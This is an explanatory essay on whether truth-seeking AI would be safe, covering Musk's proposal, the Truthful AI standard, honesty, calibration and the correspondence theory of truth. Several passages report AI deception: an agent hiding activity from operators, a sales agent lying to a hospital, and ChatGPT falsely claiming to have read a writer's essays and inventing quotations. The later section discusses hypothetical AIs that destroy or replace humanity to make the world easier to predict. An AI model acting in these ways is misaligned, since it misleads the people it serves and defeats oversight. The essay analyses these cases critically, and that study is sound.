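# Truth-seeking AI: whether it would be safe, and what the correspondence theory of truth asks of it

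## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

Truth-seeking AI is artificial intelligence that its developers design to pursue the truth, hoping this will also make it safe. The idea mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer questions fluently but sometimes falsely. "Truth" here is meant in the sense of the correspondence theory, in which a statement is true when it matches how the world is.

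The best-known version of the proposal comes from Elon Musk. In a television interview that aired on 17 April 2023, he announced a rival to ChatGPT called TruthGPT, a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). He accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "training the AI to lie", as TechCentral (2023) reported. In an excerpt in ThePrint's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI platform*, he said this approach "might be the best path to safety", since an AI that cared about understanding the universe would find people too interesting to wipe out. Musk's company xAI later released a chatbot called Grok, and SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, still describes Grok as truth-seeking. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026),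 a prospectus for investors, defines truth seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

An older and more modest version comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an academic paper that proposes standards under which AI systems would rarely state falsehoods. The standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. The paper starts with a ban on all falsehoods and narrows it for two reasons. Nobody always knows which statements are false, so a workable standard can only cover those that are unacceptably likely to be false. It would also be unfair to penalise an AI system for an error if all the information it had supported the statement.

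Whether a claim breaks the standard depends on the context and on how confidently the system states it. A claim that is more likely true than false can still break the standard if its wording suggests much more certainty than the evidence supports. Evans and colleagues would let a system suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. A system may also decline to answer.

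They expect this to protect people from being deceived when they believe what AI systems tell them, which might avert some of the worst AI-assisted catastrophes. They also expect it to give people good reason to trust AI statements, so that an AI could, for example, act as a neutral third party in a business deal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) later makes a similar case for safety through a predictor that developers train to be accurate and honest.

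These are promises of different kinds of safety, and a verdict on the proposal has to cover both. One kind is fewer harms from false outputs, such as the harm to a patient who takes the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice. The other is the absence of harmful goal pursuit. An AI agent, meaning a system that plans and acts over many steps, might finish a task by hiding its activity from its operators, and it could do so without ever getting a fact about the world wrong. A safe system does well on both counts. (True statements can do harm too, for instance a working recipe for a poison, but greater accuracy is no remedy for that.)

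### Three meanings of truth-seeking

"Truth-seeking" conflates three properties that a system can have separately. It can state truths. It can inquire well, which means looking for evidence against its current view and revising that view when the evidence contradicts it. Or it can value truth as a final goal, pursuing it for its own sake. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) draws part of this distinction by listing truthfulness, meaning not asserting false statements, separately from a disposition to pursue accuracy and revise beliefs.

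Suppose a hospital wants to know whether two drugs are safe together. A simple program looks the pair up in a well-checked handbook and prints the entry. It states a truth without investigating anything or having any goals. The manufacturer of one of the drugs runs an AI agent whose goal is sales. The agent reads every trial, looks for results that contradict its estimate of the risk and corrects the estimate when it finds them, because knowing the real risk helps it to sell. It inquires well, but then falsely tells the hospital that the combination is harmless. An agent that valued truth for its own sake could still investigate poorly, trusting the first paper it finds. It might also give the hospital a false answer if that got it access to more patients to study.

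Evans and colleagues' standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods concerns only what a system states, not why it states it. SpaceX's definition refers to pursuit and evidence, so it describes inquiry. Musk's argument for safety needs a third property, that the AI cares about the truth. Evidence that a model makes few factual errors is therefore directly relevant to the proposal of Evans and colleagues but only loosely relevant to Musk's.

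### How developers train a language model

Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. It repeats this over a body of text that often contains hundreds of billions of words or more (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*). This trains the model to predict what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Where people have written that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, training makes the model more likely to predict that claim.

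The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, something scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people who rate the answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to an equation is correct or a program passes its tests. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. If someone asks for the temperature, the answer scores 1 if it matches the measurement and 0 if it does not. The station does not measure sunshine, so the developers cannot check answers about it, even though the system may be able to infer it from the other readings.

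### Truthful and honest

A system is truthful when its statements match the world, and honest when its statements match what it itself represents as true. Evans and colleagues write the strictest versions as implications, and add a property for beliefs:

- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
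- Undeluded: for every statement S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it says only what it believes and its beliefs are true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee that its statements are true. Evans and colleagues consider a fully truthful system almost certain to be honest as well. A dishonest one would need its misreports to cancel out its mistaken beliefs every time. A system that believes nothing and never speaks counts as honest, undeluded and truthful, so a developer has to ask for useful answers separately.

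Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, as Jones and Bergen explain. Evans and colleagues use a thin notion of belief. On their view, a good method of ascribing beliefs to a system would identify beliefs that predict what the system does where it is competent, and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. "Believed" has that thin sense below.

The weather reporter example shows how an answer can be true without being honest, or the reverse. Friedl and colleagues imagine that the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" from then on. If the system then answers a question with "There is no wind," the answer's truth depends on the air outside, while its honesty depends on what the system has worked out from the rest of the data.

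| "There is no wind" | Believed | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|
| **True** (the air is still) | The system accepts the reading, and the air happens to be still. Truthful and honest. | The system wrongly infers a wind from the other readings but repeats the jammed one. Truthful by luck, and dishonest. |
| **False** (a wind is blowing) | The system has no sign of the fault and accepts the reading. Honest but not truthful. | The system correctly infers a wind but repeats the jammed reading, because the people who score its answers see only that. Neither truthful nor honest. |

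*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, calls a false statement incompetence if the system believes it and dishonesty if the system disbelieves it. The cell for true statements that the system disbelieves is easy to overlook because they do no immediate harm. The answer would pass a check against the weather, but the same habit of repeating the reading would produce a falsehood on the next windy day.

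Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as their main target, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first finding out what an AI system believes. They also saw a loophole in honesty. If training rewards a falsehood and penalises dishonesty, the system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. The bottom left cell would then hold errors that benefit somebody. Another difficulty is that a group of connected AI systems may produce a falsehood although no identifiable part of it has stated anything it disbelieves. They compare such a group to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. One might well think that the company has lied even though she has not.

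### Hallucination, disinformation and deception

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Typically, the statement is false and the model believes it, or it falls outside the table because the model has no belief about it. For example, a model asked for an obscure person's birthday may give a date without representing any date as true. A correct date would still be a hallucination if it was unsupported, so hallucinations can also appear in the top row. A model might also present a reference as real while internally representing it as invented, which would make the hallucination dishonest. Jones and Bergen use the word for falsehoods that occur more or less at random, as opposed to those that vary with what the model has to gain.

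Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to mislead. That someone may be a person using a model as an instrument, so the model's own beliefs do not determine whether its output is disinformation. A propagandist who feeds a model forged documents may get falsehoods that the model believes, while one who orders a fake news story will probably get falsehoods that it disbelieves. An accurate list of one party's scandals that omits the other party's can be disinformation even though every statement in it is true. Disinformation can therefore consist of true or false statements, and the model may believe or disbelieve either kind, although it would be a strange accident for the statements to be both true and disbelieved.

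Deception is causing a false belief in someone because this serves the deceiver's goal. Most deceptive statements are false, and the speaker disbelieves them. But a sales chatbot can also deceive with a true statement that it believes, such as announcing on a product's first morning that no customer has ever complained. Broad truthfulness, as Evans and colleagues describe it, rules this out, but their narrower standard against false statements does not. If a system tries to mislead but says something true by mistake, its statement is true but disbelieved by the system, and it deceives the listener only if they misinterpret it.

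Researchers use these words differently. Evans and colleagues call a falsehood a lie if some process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. This definition does not depend on what the system believes, so their lies can fall in either false cell. Jones and Bergen use "deception" even for accidental falsehoods that mislead, and keep "strategic deception" for systems that can give the true answer when incentives favour it but give a misleading one when incentives favour that instead. "Strategic deception" comes closest to deception as defined above. One possible test for it is to change the incentive and see whether the answer changes.

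### Calibration and the Brier score

In the table, belief is all or nothing, but a system can also attach a probability to a statement. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers a calibrated system gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Evans and colleagues count calibration as part of broad truthfulness. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, treats it as part of honesty in guidance that *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces.

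Three forecasters predict the chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The first says 80% every day and is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster's gap is 0.2 on the eight wet days and 0.8 on the two dry days, which gives a score of (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. The second is certain of rain every day, so the gap is 0 on the wet days and 1 on the dry days, and the score is 0.20. The third says 90% on each wet day and 10% on each dry day, so every gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.01. That is far better than the other two scores, although the third forecaster is not well calibrated. It rained every time the forecast was 90%, so the forecasts were too cautious. A forecaster who knows only the long-run average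 can be well calibrated with very little accuracy.

The Brier score also gives a forecaster a reason to report its real opinion. Suppose a system holds that the probability of rain is *p* and reports *q*. By its own estimate, its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so any exaggeration or hedging makes the expected score worse. If *p* is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16 and reporting certainty gives 0.20, as before. Calculating the score requires a record of whether it rained, and no such record of the outcome exists for many of the questions people ask an AI.

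## What the correspondence theory says and what it leaves open

Suppose a driver asks an AI assistant whether she can cross the river, and it replies, "The bridge is open." On the correspondence theory, the reply is true if the bridge is open and false if it is not, regardless of how many people agree with it or what led the assistant to give it. This may sound too obvious to need a theory, and for centuries philosophers hardly argued for it. Descartes wrote in 1639 that he had never had any doubts about truth, since nobody could fail to know what it is. The website Logic Museum traces the theory's name to a 1906 book by H. H. Joachim, who was attacking the theory. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence, 24.8% towards deflationism, on which there is little to explain about truth, and 6.9% towards theories that define truth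 by what people can know or justify.

### Versions of the theory

Discussions of the correspondence theory usually start with a line in Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, where he writes that it is true "to say of what is that it is" and false to deny it. By the same account, it is true to say that a closed bridge is not open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* points out that the line hardly describes how words relate to the world. Opponents of the theory therefore sometimes claim Aristotle's support. He comes closer to correspondence in the *Categories*, where he says that a man's sitting underlies the truth of the statement "He is sitting".

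Every version of the correspondence theory has to explain how a statement can be false. If true statements match something in the world and false ones match nothing, a false statement seems to be about nothing, and it is hard to see how it states anything. Plato's answer in the *Sophist* was that the parts of a sentence have different functions. In "Theaetetus sits", the name picks out a man and the verb ascribes a state to him. If he is standing, the sentence is false, although the man exists and so does sitting. Similarly, an AI can refer to a real bridge and wrongly ascribe to it a condition that real bridges are often in.

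Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore explained truth in terms of facts. In the chapter *Truth and Falsehood* from *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell first observes that beliefs can be mistaken, whereas direct acquaintance with a thing cannot. He then proposes that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact" and false when there is none. For the belief that the bridge is open, the corresponding fact is the bridge's being open. This fact is different from the bridge, which would still be there if the police closed it. Russell and Moore were defending realism, the view that the world is as it is regardless of what anyone thinks, so it mattered to them that the fact did not depend on the belief.

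Other correspondence theorists say that a false statement corresponds to a state of affairs that does not obtain. One reason is that Russell's formula, read strictly, would count a table as false, because a table does not correspond to any fact either. The drawback is that snow's being green must then exist in some sense, as a state of affairs that does not obtain.

In a 1950 paper, J. L. Austin agreed that "it takes two to make a truth", but he thought that philosophers were reading the structure of their sentences into the world. On his version, conventions link a whole statement to a state of affairs, and the two need not have matching parts. For example, a green lamp at the end of a bridge can signal that the bridge is open, although no part of the lamp stands for the bridge or for being open. But people and language models constantly produce sentences that nobody has used before, and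 there cannot be a separate convention for each of them. The meanings of a new sentence's words, and the way they combine, must determine what the world has to be like for the sentence to be true.

Alfred Tarski showed how this can work. Let p be a sentence and X a name for that sentence. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, counted a definition of truth as adequate only if it implied every equivalence of this form:

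X is true if, and only if, p.

For the assistant's reply, the equivalence is:

"The bridge is open" is true if, and only if, the bridge is open.

"The bridge is open" is true if and only if the bridge is open. The left side of this statement mentions a sentence, and the right side uses that sentence to describe a bridge. The statement looks empty only because both sides are in English. A German speaker who reads that "The bridge is open" is true *genau dann, wenn die Brücke offen ist* learns when the English sentence is true.

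Tarski's method derives these equivalences from the parts of sentences. Names denote objects, and objects satisfy predicates. If "the bridge" is a name, "The bridge is open" is true when the object that name denotes satisfies "x is open". Further rules cover the logical words. An object satisfies "x is not open" if it does not satisfy "x is open", and a sentence with "and" is true if both halves are. So "The bridge is open and the tunnel is not" is true exactly when the bridge satisfies "x is open" and the tunnel does not. This follows from the rules, without a separate convention for that sentence.

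A language that can describe the truth of its own sentences runs into a paradox, because "This sentence is false" would be false if it were true and true if it were false. Tarski concluded that truth for a language has to be defined in another, essentially stronger language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this definition, which does not mention facts, is a correspondence theory. Karl Popper and Hartry Field built on it to defend versions of correspondence, while deflationists think the equivalences are all there is to know about truth. The main question is what it takes for a word to denote something. A definition that simply listed what each name denotes would imply the right equivalences without explaining how any word connects to the world. Field hoped for a causal explanation of that connection.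 Donald Davidson thought that satisfaction was all that remained of the old idea of correspondence, and that it needed no explanation. The same question comes up with language models, because people who doubt that a model's sentences can be true usually doubt that its words denote anything.

Despite these differences, every version needs a bearer of truth, a piece of the world, and a relation between them.

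| Version | Bearer | Piece of the world | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato and Aristotle | A sentence or judgment with a subject and a predicate | The bridge | The bridge is in the state that the predicate ascribes to it |
| Russell and Moore | A belief | The fact that the bridge is open | The belief corresponds to the fact |
| Austin | A statement that someone makes on a particular occasion | The state of the bridge at the time | Conventions link the whole statement to that state |
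| Tarski | A sentence of a specified language | The bridge | "The bridge" denotes it, and it satisfies "x is open" |

The choice of truth-bearer has practical consequences for AI. Philosophers usually call the content that words express on a particular occasion a proposition, and it is this content that is true or false. The words "The bridge is open" are neither true nor false on their own, because they don't settle which bridge or what time is meant. If it is a drawbridge, the meaning also depends on who is asking, since a sailor calls it open when the roadway is up and a driver when it is down. A program that marks an AI's answers by comparing strings of words can therefore make mistakes, because the same words can express different propositions.

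### Truth conditions and tests of truth

The truth condition of a statement is what would have to be the case for it to be true. The truth condition of the assistant's reply is that cars can cross the bridge the driver means at the time she asks. A test of truth is a way to find out whether a statement is true. The assistant could read the highway agency's web page, look at a traffic camera or ask someone who has just crossed. The page may be out of date, the camera may show the wrong bridge and the person may be lying, but none of this changes the truth condition.

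Nothing in the correspondence theory favours one of these tests over another, or guarantees that a test exists. "The old wooden bridge here was open on the morning of 9 March 1430" has a truth condition too, and quite possibly nobody will ever know whether it was met. "Correspondence fixes the target", as Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, puts it, and it leaves open how anyone is to hit it. (His own topic is whether an AI system, together with its tools and checkers, can detect and repair new errors.)

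AI developers can easily confuse the two, because they often use "accuracy" to mean agreement with a set of reference answers, which they call the ground truth. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, object that accuracy in this sense is not truth. Suppose the reference answer for the bridge is "open", but the bridge has since closed because a ship hit one of its piers. An assistant that says "open" gets full marks but is wrong. The correspondence theory explains why Li and colleagues are right about this. But they also want truth to involve justification and resilience to error, which seems too demanding. If the driver guesses that the bridge is open and happens to be right, what she says is true, even though she has no good reason to rely on it.

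### Objections and replies

The lack of a test has probably turned more philosophers against the theory than anything else. Kant raised the underlying worry that nobody can step outside their own mind and compare a belief with the world as it is in itself, although he took it for granted that truth is the agreement of a cognition with its object. The objection is that if truth is correspondence, knowledge would require this comparison, and so nobody could know anything about the world.

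The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several replies. On standard definitions, knowing something requires a true and justified belief, but the knower does not first have to establish that the belief corresponds to a fact. People knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew that water was H₂O, and even a chemist can identify the liquid in her glass by tasting it. Similarly, a driver who sees lorries crossing the bridge learns that it is open without comparing her belief with anything. The rival theories may be no better off, since checking that a belief fits with all of one's other beliefs is hardly easier than checking the bridge.

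These replies seem to answer the objection that correspondence makes knowledge impossible, but they are less reassuring for an AI developer. Training requires a score, which a program has to calculate from something such as a camera image, a database entry or a person's verdict. A developer can look for a better test, but she cannot feed the bridge itself into the program.

Another objection is that some true statements do not seem to match anything. "There is no toll on this bridge" may be true, but it is odd to think that the world contains the absence of a toll as well as the bridge. Russell felt compelled to accept negative facts. A simpler approach is to say that "There is a toll on this bridge" is false because it matches no fact, and that this alone makes its negation true. That means giving up the attractive principle that every truth has something in the world that makes it true.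 David Armstrong tried to save the principle by adding one fact, that the positive facts are all the facts there are.

General statements raise a similar problem. A list of open bridges isn't enough to make "Every bridge in the county is open" true. An inspector who had visited twelve open bridges would also need to know that there was no thirteenth. Russell and Armstrong accepted general facts, but Wittgenstein did not. Statements about what would have happened are harder still, such as "The bridge would be open today if the council had repaired it last year." Nobody has a simple rule for working out whether such a statement is true from the truth or falsehood of its parts, and an AI that gives explanations or advice makes claims of this kind all the time.

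Mathematics is almost the reverse of the bridge case, where everybody knows what would make the statement true but the test may fail. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, "7 is prime" corresponds to. Hume thought that truths of this kind agree with relations between ideas, and that other truths agree with matters of fact. Yet anyone can test whether 7 is prime by trying the possible divisors, and a computer can check a long formal proof line by line. A developer can therefore train a model to get mathematics right without knowing what makes mathematical statements true.

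Moral statements are a problem in both respects. Take "It was wrong to close the bridge without warning". Some philosophers think that such a sentence expresses an attitude or a command and is neither true nor false. Others, called error theorists, think that all claims of this kind are false. Reductionists match them with facts of a less puzzling kind, for example about how people in a society behave, and realists simply accept that there are moral facts. An AI that stated only truths would have to stay silent on moral questions if the first group is right. If the error theorists are right, it could not even call torture wrong. Pluralists offer a compromise on which truth consists in correspondence for bridges and in something else, perhaps coherence, for ethics. But "The council wrongly closed the bridge" is partly about each, and it is unclear which kind of truth it would have. (Whether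 an AI that knew moral truths would act on them is a separate question.)

Deflationists think the search for a relation is a mistake. They say that calling "The bridge is open" true is just saying that the bridge is open, and that "it corresponds to the fact that the bridge is open" is a long-winded way of saying the same thing. Correspondence theorists reply that a separate equivalence for each sentence does not give a general account of what true sentences have in common. Deflationists answer that truth does not need a general account because it plays no serious role in explanations.

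Whether deflationists are right makes little difference to judging what an AI says. They agree that the assistant's reply is true only if the bridge is open, and most of them are realists about things like bridges. The dispute matters more if one hopes that an AI could value truth for its own sake, because on the deflationary view there may be no single property for it to value. The AI could still aim to say that the bridge is open only if the bridge is open, that snow is white only if snow is white, and so on. That might well be enough in practice, though it is a less inspiring goal.

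### What rival theories would have an AI optimise

On a coherence theory, a belief is true if it fits with a system of other beliefs. A developer who adopted this as her target would reward a model for being consistent with itself and with some body of accepted text. This is attractive because a program can look for contradictions between texts without anyone having to check the things they describe. But suppose the model learned from text written before May, and a bridge closed in June. Everything it says about the bridge, the traffic and the bus timetable may be consistent but out of date. Russell made the same point about novels, which can be consistent throughout without being true.

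Two coherent systems can also conflict with each other. The bridge may be closed according to all the police records and open according to everything on a navigation company's map. A coherence theorist then seems to have to say that both are right, or that truth is relative to a system. She could deny that such a case is possible, but it is hard to see why it would be impossible unless people's beliefs determined whether the bridge was open. Coherence is still useful as a test, since contradictory statements cannot both be true. How much training on coherence improves a model is an empirical question.

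Pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey connect truth with success in practice. James accepted that truth means agreement with reality and wanted to know what that agreement amounts to. A developer who applied pragmatism more crudely would reward the assistant whenever its answer worked out well for the driver, even if it falsely told her that the bridge was closed and the detour turned out to be quicker. Practical success can still be an excellent test of truth. A driver who wrongly believes that the bridge is open will find out when she reaches the barrier, though she won't discover an error that merely sends her on a pleasant detour.

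Real training mixes these standards. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, first learned to continue text from the internet. This favours whatever people write often, so it is closest to a consensus theory of truth. Larger versions of GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed InstructGPT, sometimes completed "Two plus two equals" with "five", probably because so many people quote that sum from George Orwell's *1984*. OpenAI then had about 40 contractors rank InstructGPT's answers, and told them to look for helpful, truthful and harmless ones. Helpfulness is a pragmatist's standard. To judge truthfulness, a contractor might draw on her experience of how things are, or ask whether the answer fitted with what she already believed. The contractors often disagreed. This stage removed nearly all the "fives", but the resulting score blends popularity, usefulness, coherence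 and correspondence, and we can't tell from a high score which of them produced it.

### Whether a model's sentences can correspond to anything

So far the assistant's words have been about a bridge. Some philosophers and linguists think that a language model's words are not about anything. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn what it means. They imagine two people, stranded on separate islands, who write to each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It cannot see either island, but it learns to predict the messages so well that it tries to impersonate one of the correspondents. It might notice that "The bridge is open" usually gets the reply "Then I'll come over". But it has never met a bridge, and on Bender and Koller's view no quantity of messages could teach it what one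 is. (Models that also learn from images are not quite in the octopus's position.)

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that words can refer to things their user knows almost nothing about. Suppose some ants happen to trace the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke texts the same words to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has only ever read one sentence about Peano, which contained the same mistake, so the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, most people cannot tell elms from beeches, but they are still wrong if they point at an elm and call it a beech.

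A language model also gets its words from people who used them to talk about things. Its input is therefore more than bare form, even if the model has no access to the history that connects the word "bridge" to bridges. It is still unclear whether a model belongs to the linguistic community as Luke does, and Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) suggests a weaker requirement: a word can refer derivatively if a suitable causal chain leads from it back to a human original. Even a simple program that copies human text would then produce words that refer, much as a photocopier does.

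This answers only part of the octopus argument. Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn how words relate to things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the system's words refer to things at all. A statement can be true or false as long as its words refer, even if the system never learned how they do. If the octopus sends "The bridge is open" and it picked up the word "bridge" from islanders talking about a bridge, the message can be true or false even though the octopus doesn't understand it. The argument is a stronger objection to the hope that a system trained on text alone could inquire well, because inquiring well involves noticing when the world contradicts a statement.

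Another difficulty is that philosophers have commonly held that words mean something on an occasion because the speaker intends to communicate something with them. On this view, if chatbots have no such intentions, their sentences are meaningless and so can't even be false. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid this by arguing that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think this is unnecessary, because the assumption about intentions is wrong even for people. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family *Felidae*, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false about rats. The conventions of English give the word its meaning even though she didn't intend to use it.

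Stone and Stojnić then argue that a model, unlike the ants, produces real words. In training, the occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" push the model's internal representations one way, and those near "din" and "banging" push them another. The model ends up with something like two entries, each with a causal history that leads back to people's use of one of the two words. When it writes "racket", it selects one of these entries. They also argue that rules of discourse determine what words like "it" refer to. If the driver asks about the bridge and the assistant answers "It's open", the rules make "it" refer to the bridge.

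The claim about "it" is probably the weakest step, since most philosophers of language think the speaker's intentions determine what "it" refers to. If they are right, an assistant without intentions could say something true with a sentence that included the bridge's name, the date and the time, but not with "It's open". That would be strange, because the driver would rely on both sentences in the same way.

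The best evidence for Stone and Stojnić's conclusion may be the way people complain about chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays that it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was reading them, it said it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written. She complained that these statements were false. A critic who thinks that ChatGPT's sentences mean nothing can't call them false, and has to describe a made-up quotation in a roundabout way, as something that tends to give readers wrong ideas.

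Even if a model's words refer, it may be unable to tell whether its sentences are true. In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha argues that models hallucinate mainly because they do not represent propositions. They represent words and fragments of words, but only something like a whole sentence can be true or false. He thinks that properly connecting every word to the world would not solve the problem, because a model could still combine those words into a false sentence, which is again Plato's point about Theaetetus. By a proposition he means a separate unit inside the model that has a truth value, can be found and changed on its own, and is linked to a checkable state of affairs or to a good substitute such as a curated database. Part of his evidence comes from attempts to edit what models say. When researchers corrected a model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, it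 also became less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. If the model kept its facts in separate places, the researchers should have been able to correct one without affecting the other.

Mácha's thesis is compatible with Stone and Stojnić's, because a sentence can express a proposition to its reader even if the system that wrote it does not store that proposition as a unit. But his definition is demanding. The editing results show that a model's facts are entangled, which is weaker than showing that it cannot represent a claim as true. People have beliefs, though it is far from obvious that a surgeon could change one of them without affecting any others. On the thin notion of belief that Evans and colleagues use, a model could believe that the bridge is open without having a separate place for that belief. Mácha's argument therefore does not rule out honest or dishonest models in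 their sense.

Mácha also notes that a model's training text, its users' messages and its search results all contain falsehoods, and that nothing in them reliably marks which statements are true. Better representations would not fix this problem, because a model that represented "The bridge is open" perfectly would still need some way to find out whether the sentence is true.

### What the theory implies for AI outputs

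If truth is correspondence, then agreement, approval and fluency are at most evidence of it. Five assistants that all say a bridge is open provide no more evidence than one if they have all read the same outdated page. Five drivers who have each just crossed it provide more evidence than one driver would. Approval is evidence only if the person who approves knows something about the bridge. Human raters often prefer an answer that supports a user's mistake to one that corrects it, and Stone and Stojnić see this as a natural source of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Fluency is even weaker evidence, since "The bridge is open" reads just as smoothly when the bridge is closed.

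Many outputs have no fact to match. "Take the bridge" is an instruction and "Shall I find another route?" is a question, so neither can be true or false. ChatGPT offered to write Guinzburg's letter to the agent, although she had not asked for help with writing. Stone and Stojnić see such offers as a way to keep people talking to the product, and they doubt that making chatbots speak the truth would be enough to make them good. Requiring true statements would also not directly restrain an AI agent that issues commands to other software. It would not stop an assistant from telling a driver to take the bridge in a dangerous gale, as long as the assistant gave the instruction without making any claim about the weather.

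## Arguments about an AI that values truth above all else

An AI agent required to state only truths could still act badly. Elon Musk hopes to solve this by making truth the AI's final goal, so that its actions would be safe as well as its statements. He made this argument at the launch of xAI in July 2023 and again in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to a transcript on Readwise, he said at the launch that an AI should always aspire to the truth and try to "minimize the error" between what it thinks is true and what is actually true, which is close to the correspondence theory.

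The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that wants above all to understand the universe will find humanity more interesting than its absence.
2. It will look after whatever it finds interesting.
3. Developers can give an AI this goal.
4. The obvious alternative, programming a morality into the AI, raises the question of whose morality, and the morality could flip into its opposite.
5. Forcing an AI to assert falsehoods is itself dangerous.

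Therefore, the safest AI is one that is as curious and truth-seeking as possible.

Musk's conclusion follows only if an AI would look after what interests it and developers can give it the goal of seeking truth, but he doesn't state either premise explicitly. He told Patel that an AI would not necessarily adhere to its mission. The claims about programmed morality and forced falsehoods concern only the dangers of other approaches, so both could be true even if a truth-seeking AI were just as dangerous.

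Within days of the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that such an AI would be unsafe, and that nobody could build it anyway.

### Whether curiosity would protect people

Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*, quotes Musk as saying that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than humanity. That comparison, which most people would accept, leaves out what else an AI could make if it were able to rearrange the solar system. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Musk that humans are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number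 of identical robots, and that the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asks why the AI wouldn't make the robots different from each other.

It is also unclear what the AI would count as interesting. An AI that aims to minimise the error in its beliefs can learn more about the world, but it can also make the world easier to be right about. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty, so an agent that can act on the world can improve its score by making outcomes certain. Musk says that a curious AI would want to know where humanity will go, but Mowshowitz observes that this question is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". In one of Alexander's examples, an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system destroys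 the solar system, because it can be completely confident about an empty one.

A curious AI, on the other hand, might seek out whatever it cannot yet predict. It would have no reason to empty the solar system, but random noise is harder to predict than people are, so Alexander worries that the AI might eventually replace people with noise. Humans are interested in things between the perfectly predictable and the perfectly random, and their interests depend a great deal on what they care about. A developer who wanted an AI with suitable curiosity would have to give it something like human tastes and decide which people's tastes to use.

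Even an AI that found people fascinating might treat them badly. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely benefit. The AI might make half of humanity flourish and let the other half suffer as a control group. It might lose interest in flourishing once it understood it, just as scientists who built colonies of contented rats later went back to less pleasant experiments. Or it might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles and then study simulations instead.

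Musk answered a similar worry by saying that humans have set up protected zones for chimpanzees even though they could have exterminated them. But people support these reserves largely because they like chimpanzees or think it would be wrong to let them die out, and people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories out of curiosity.

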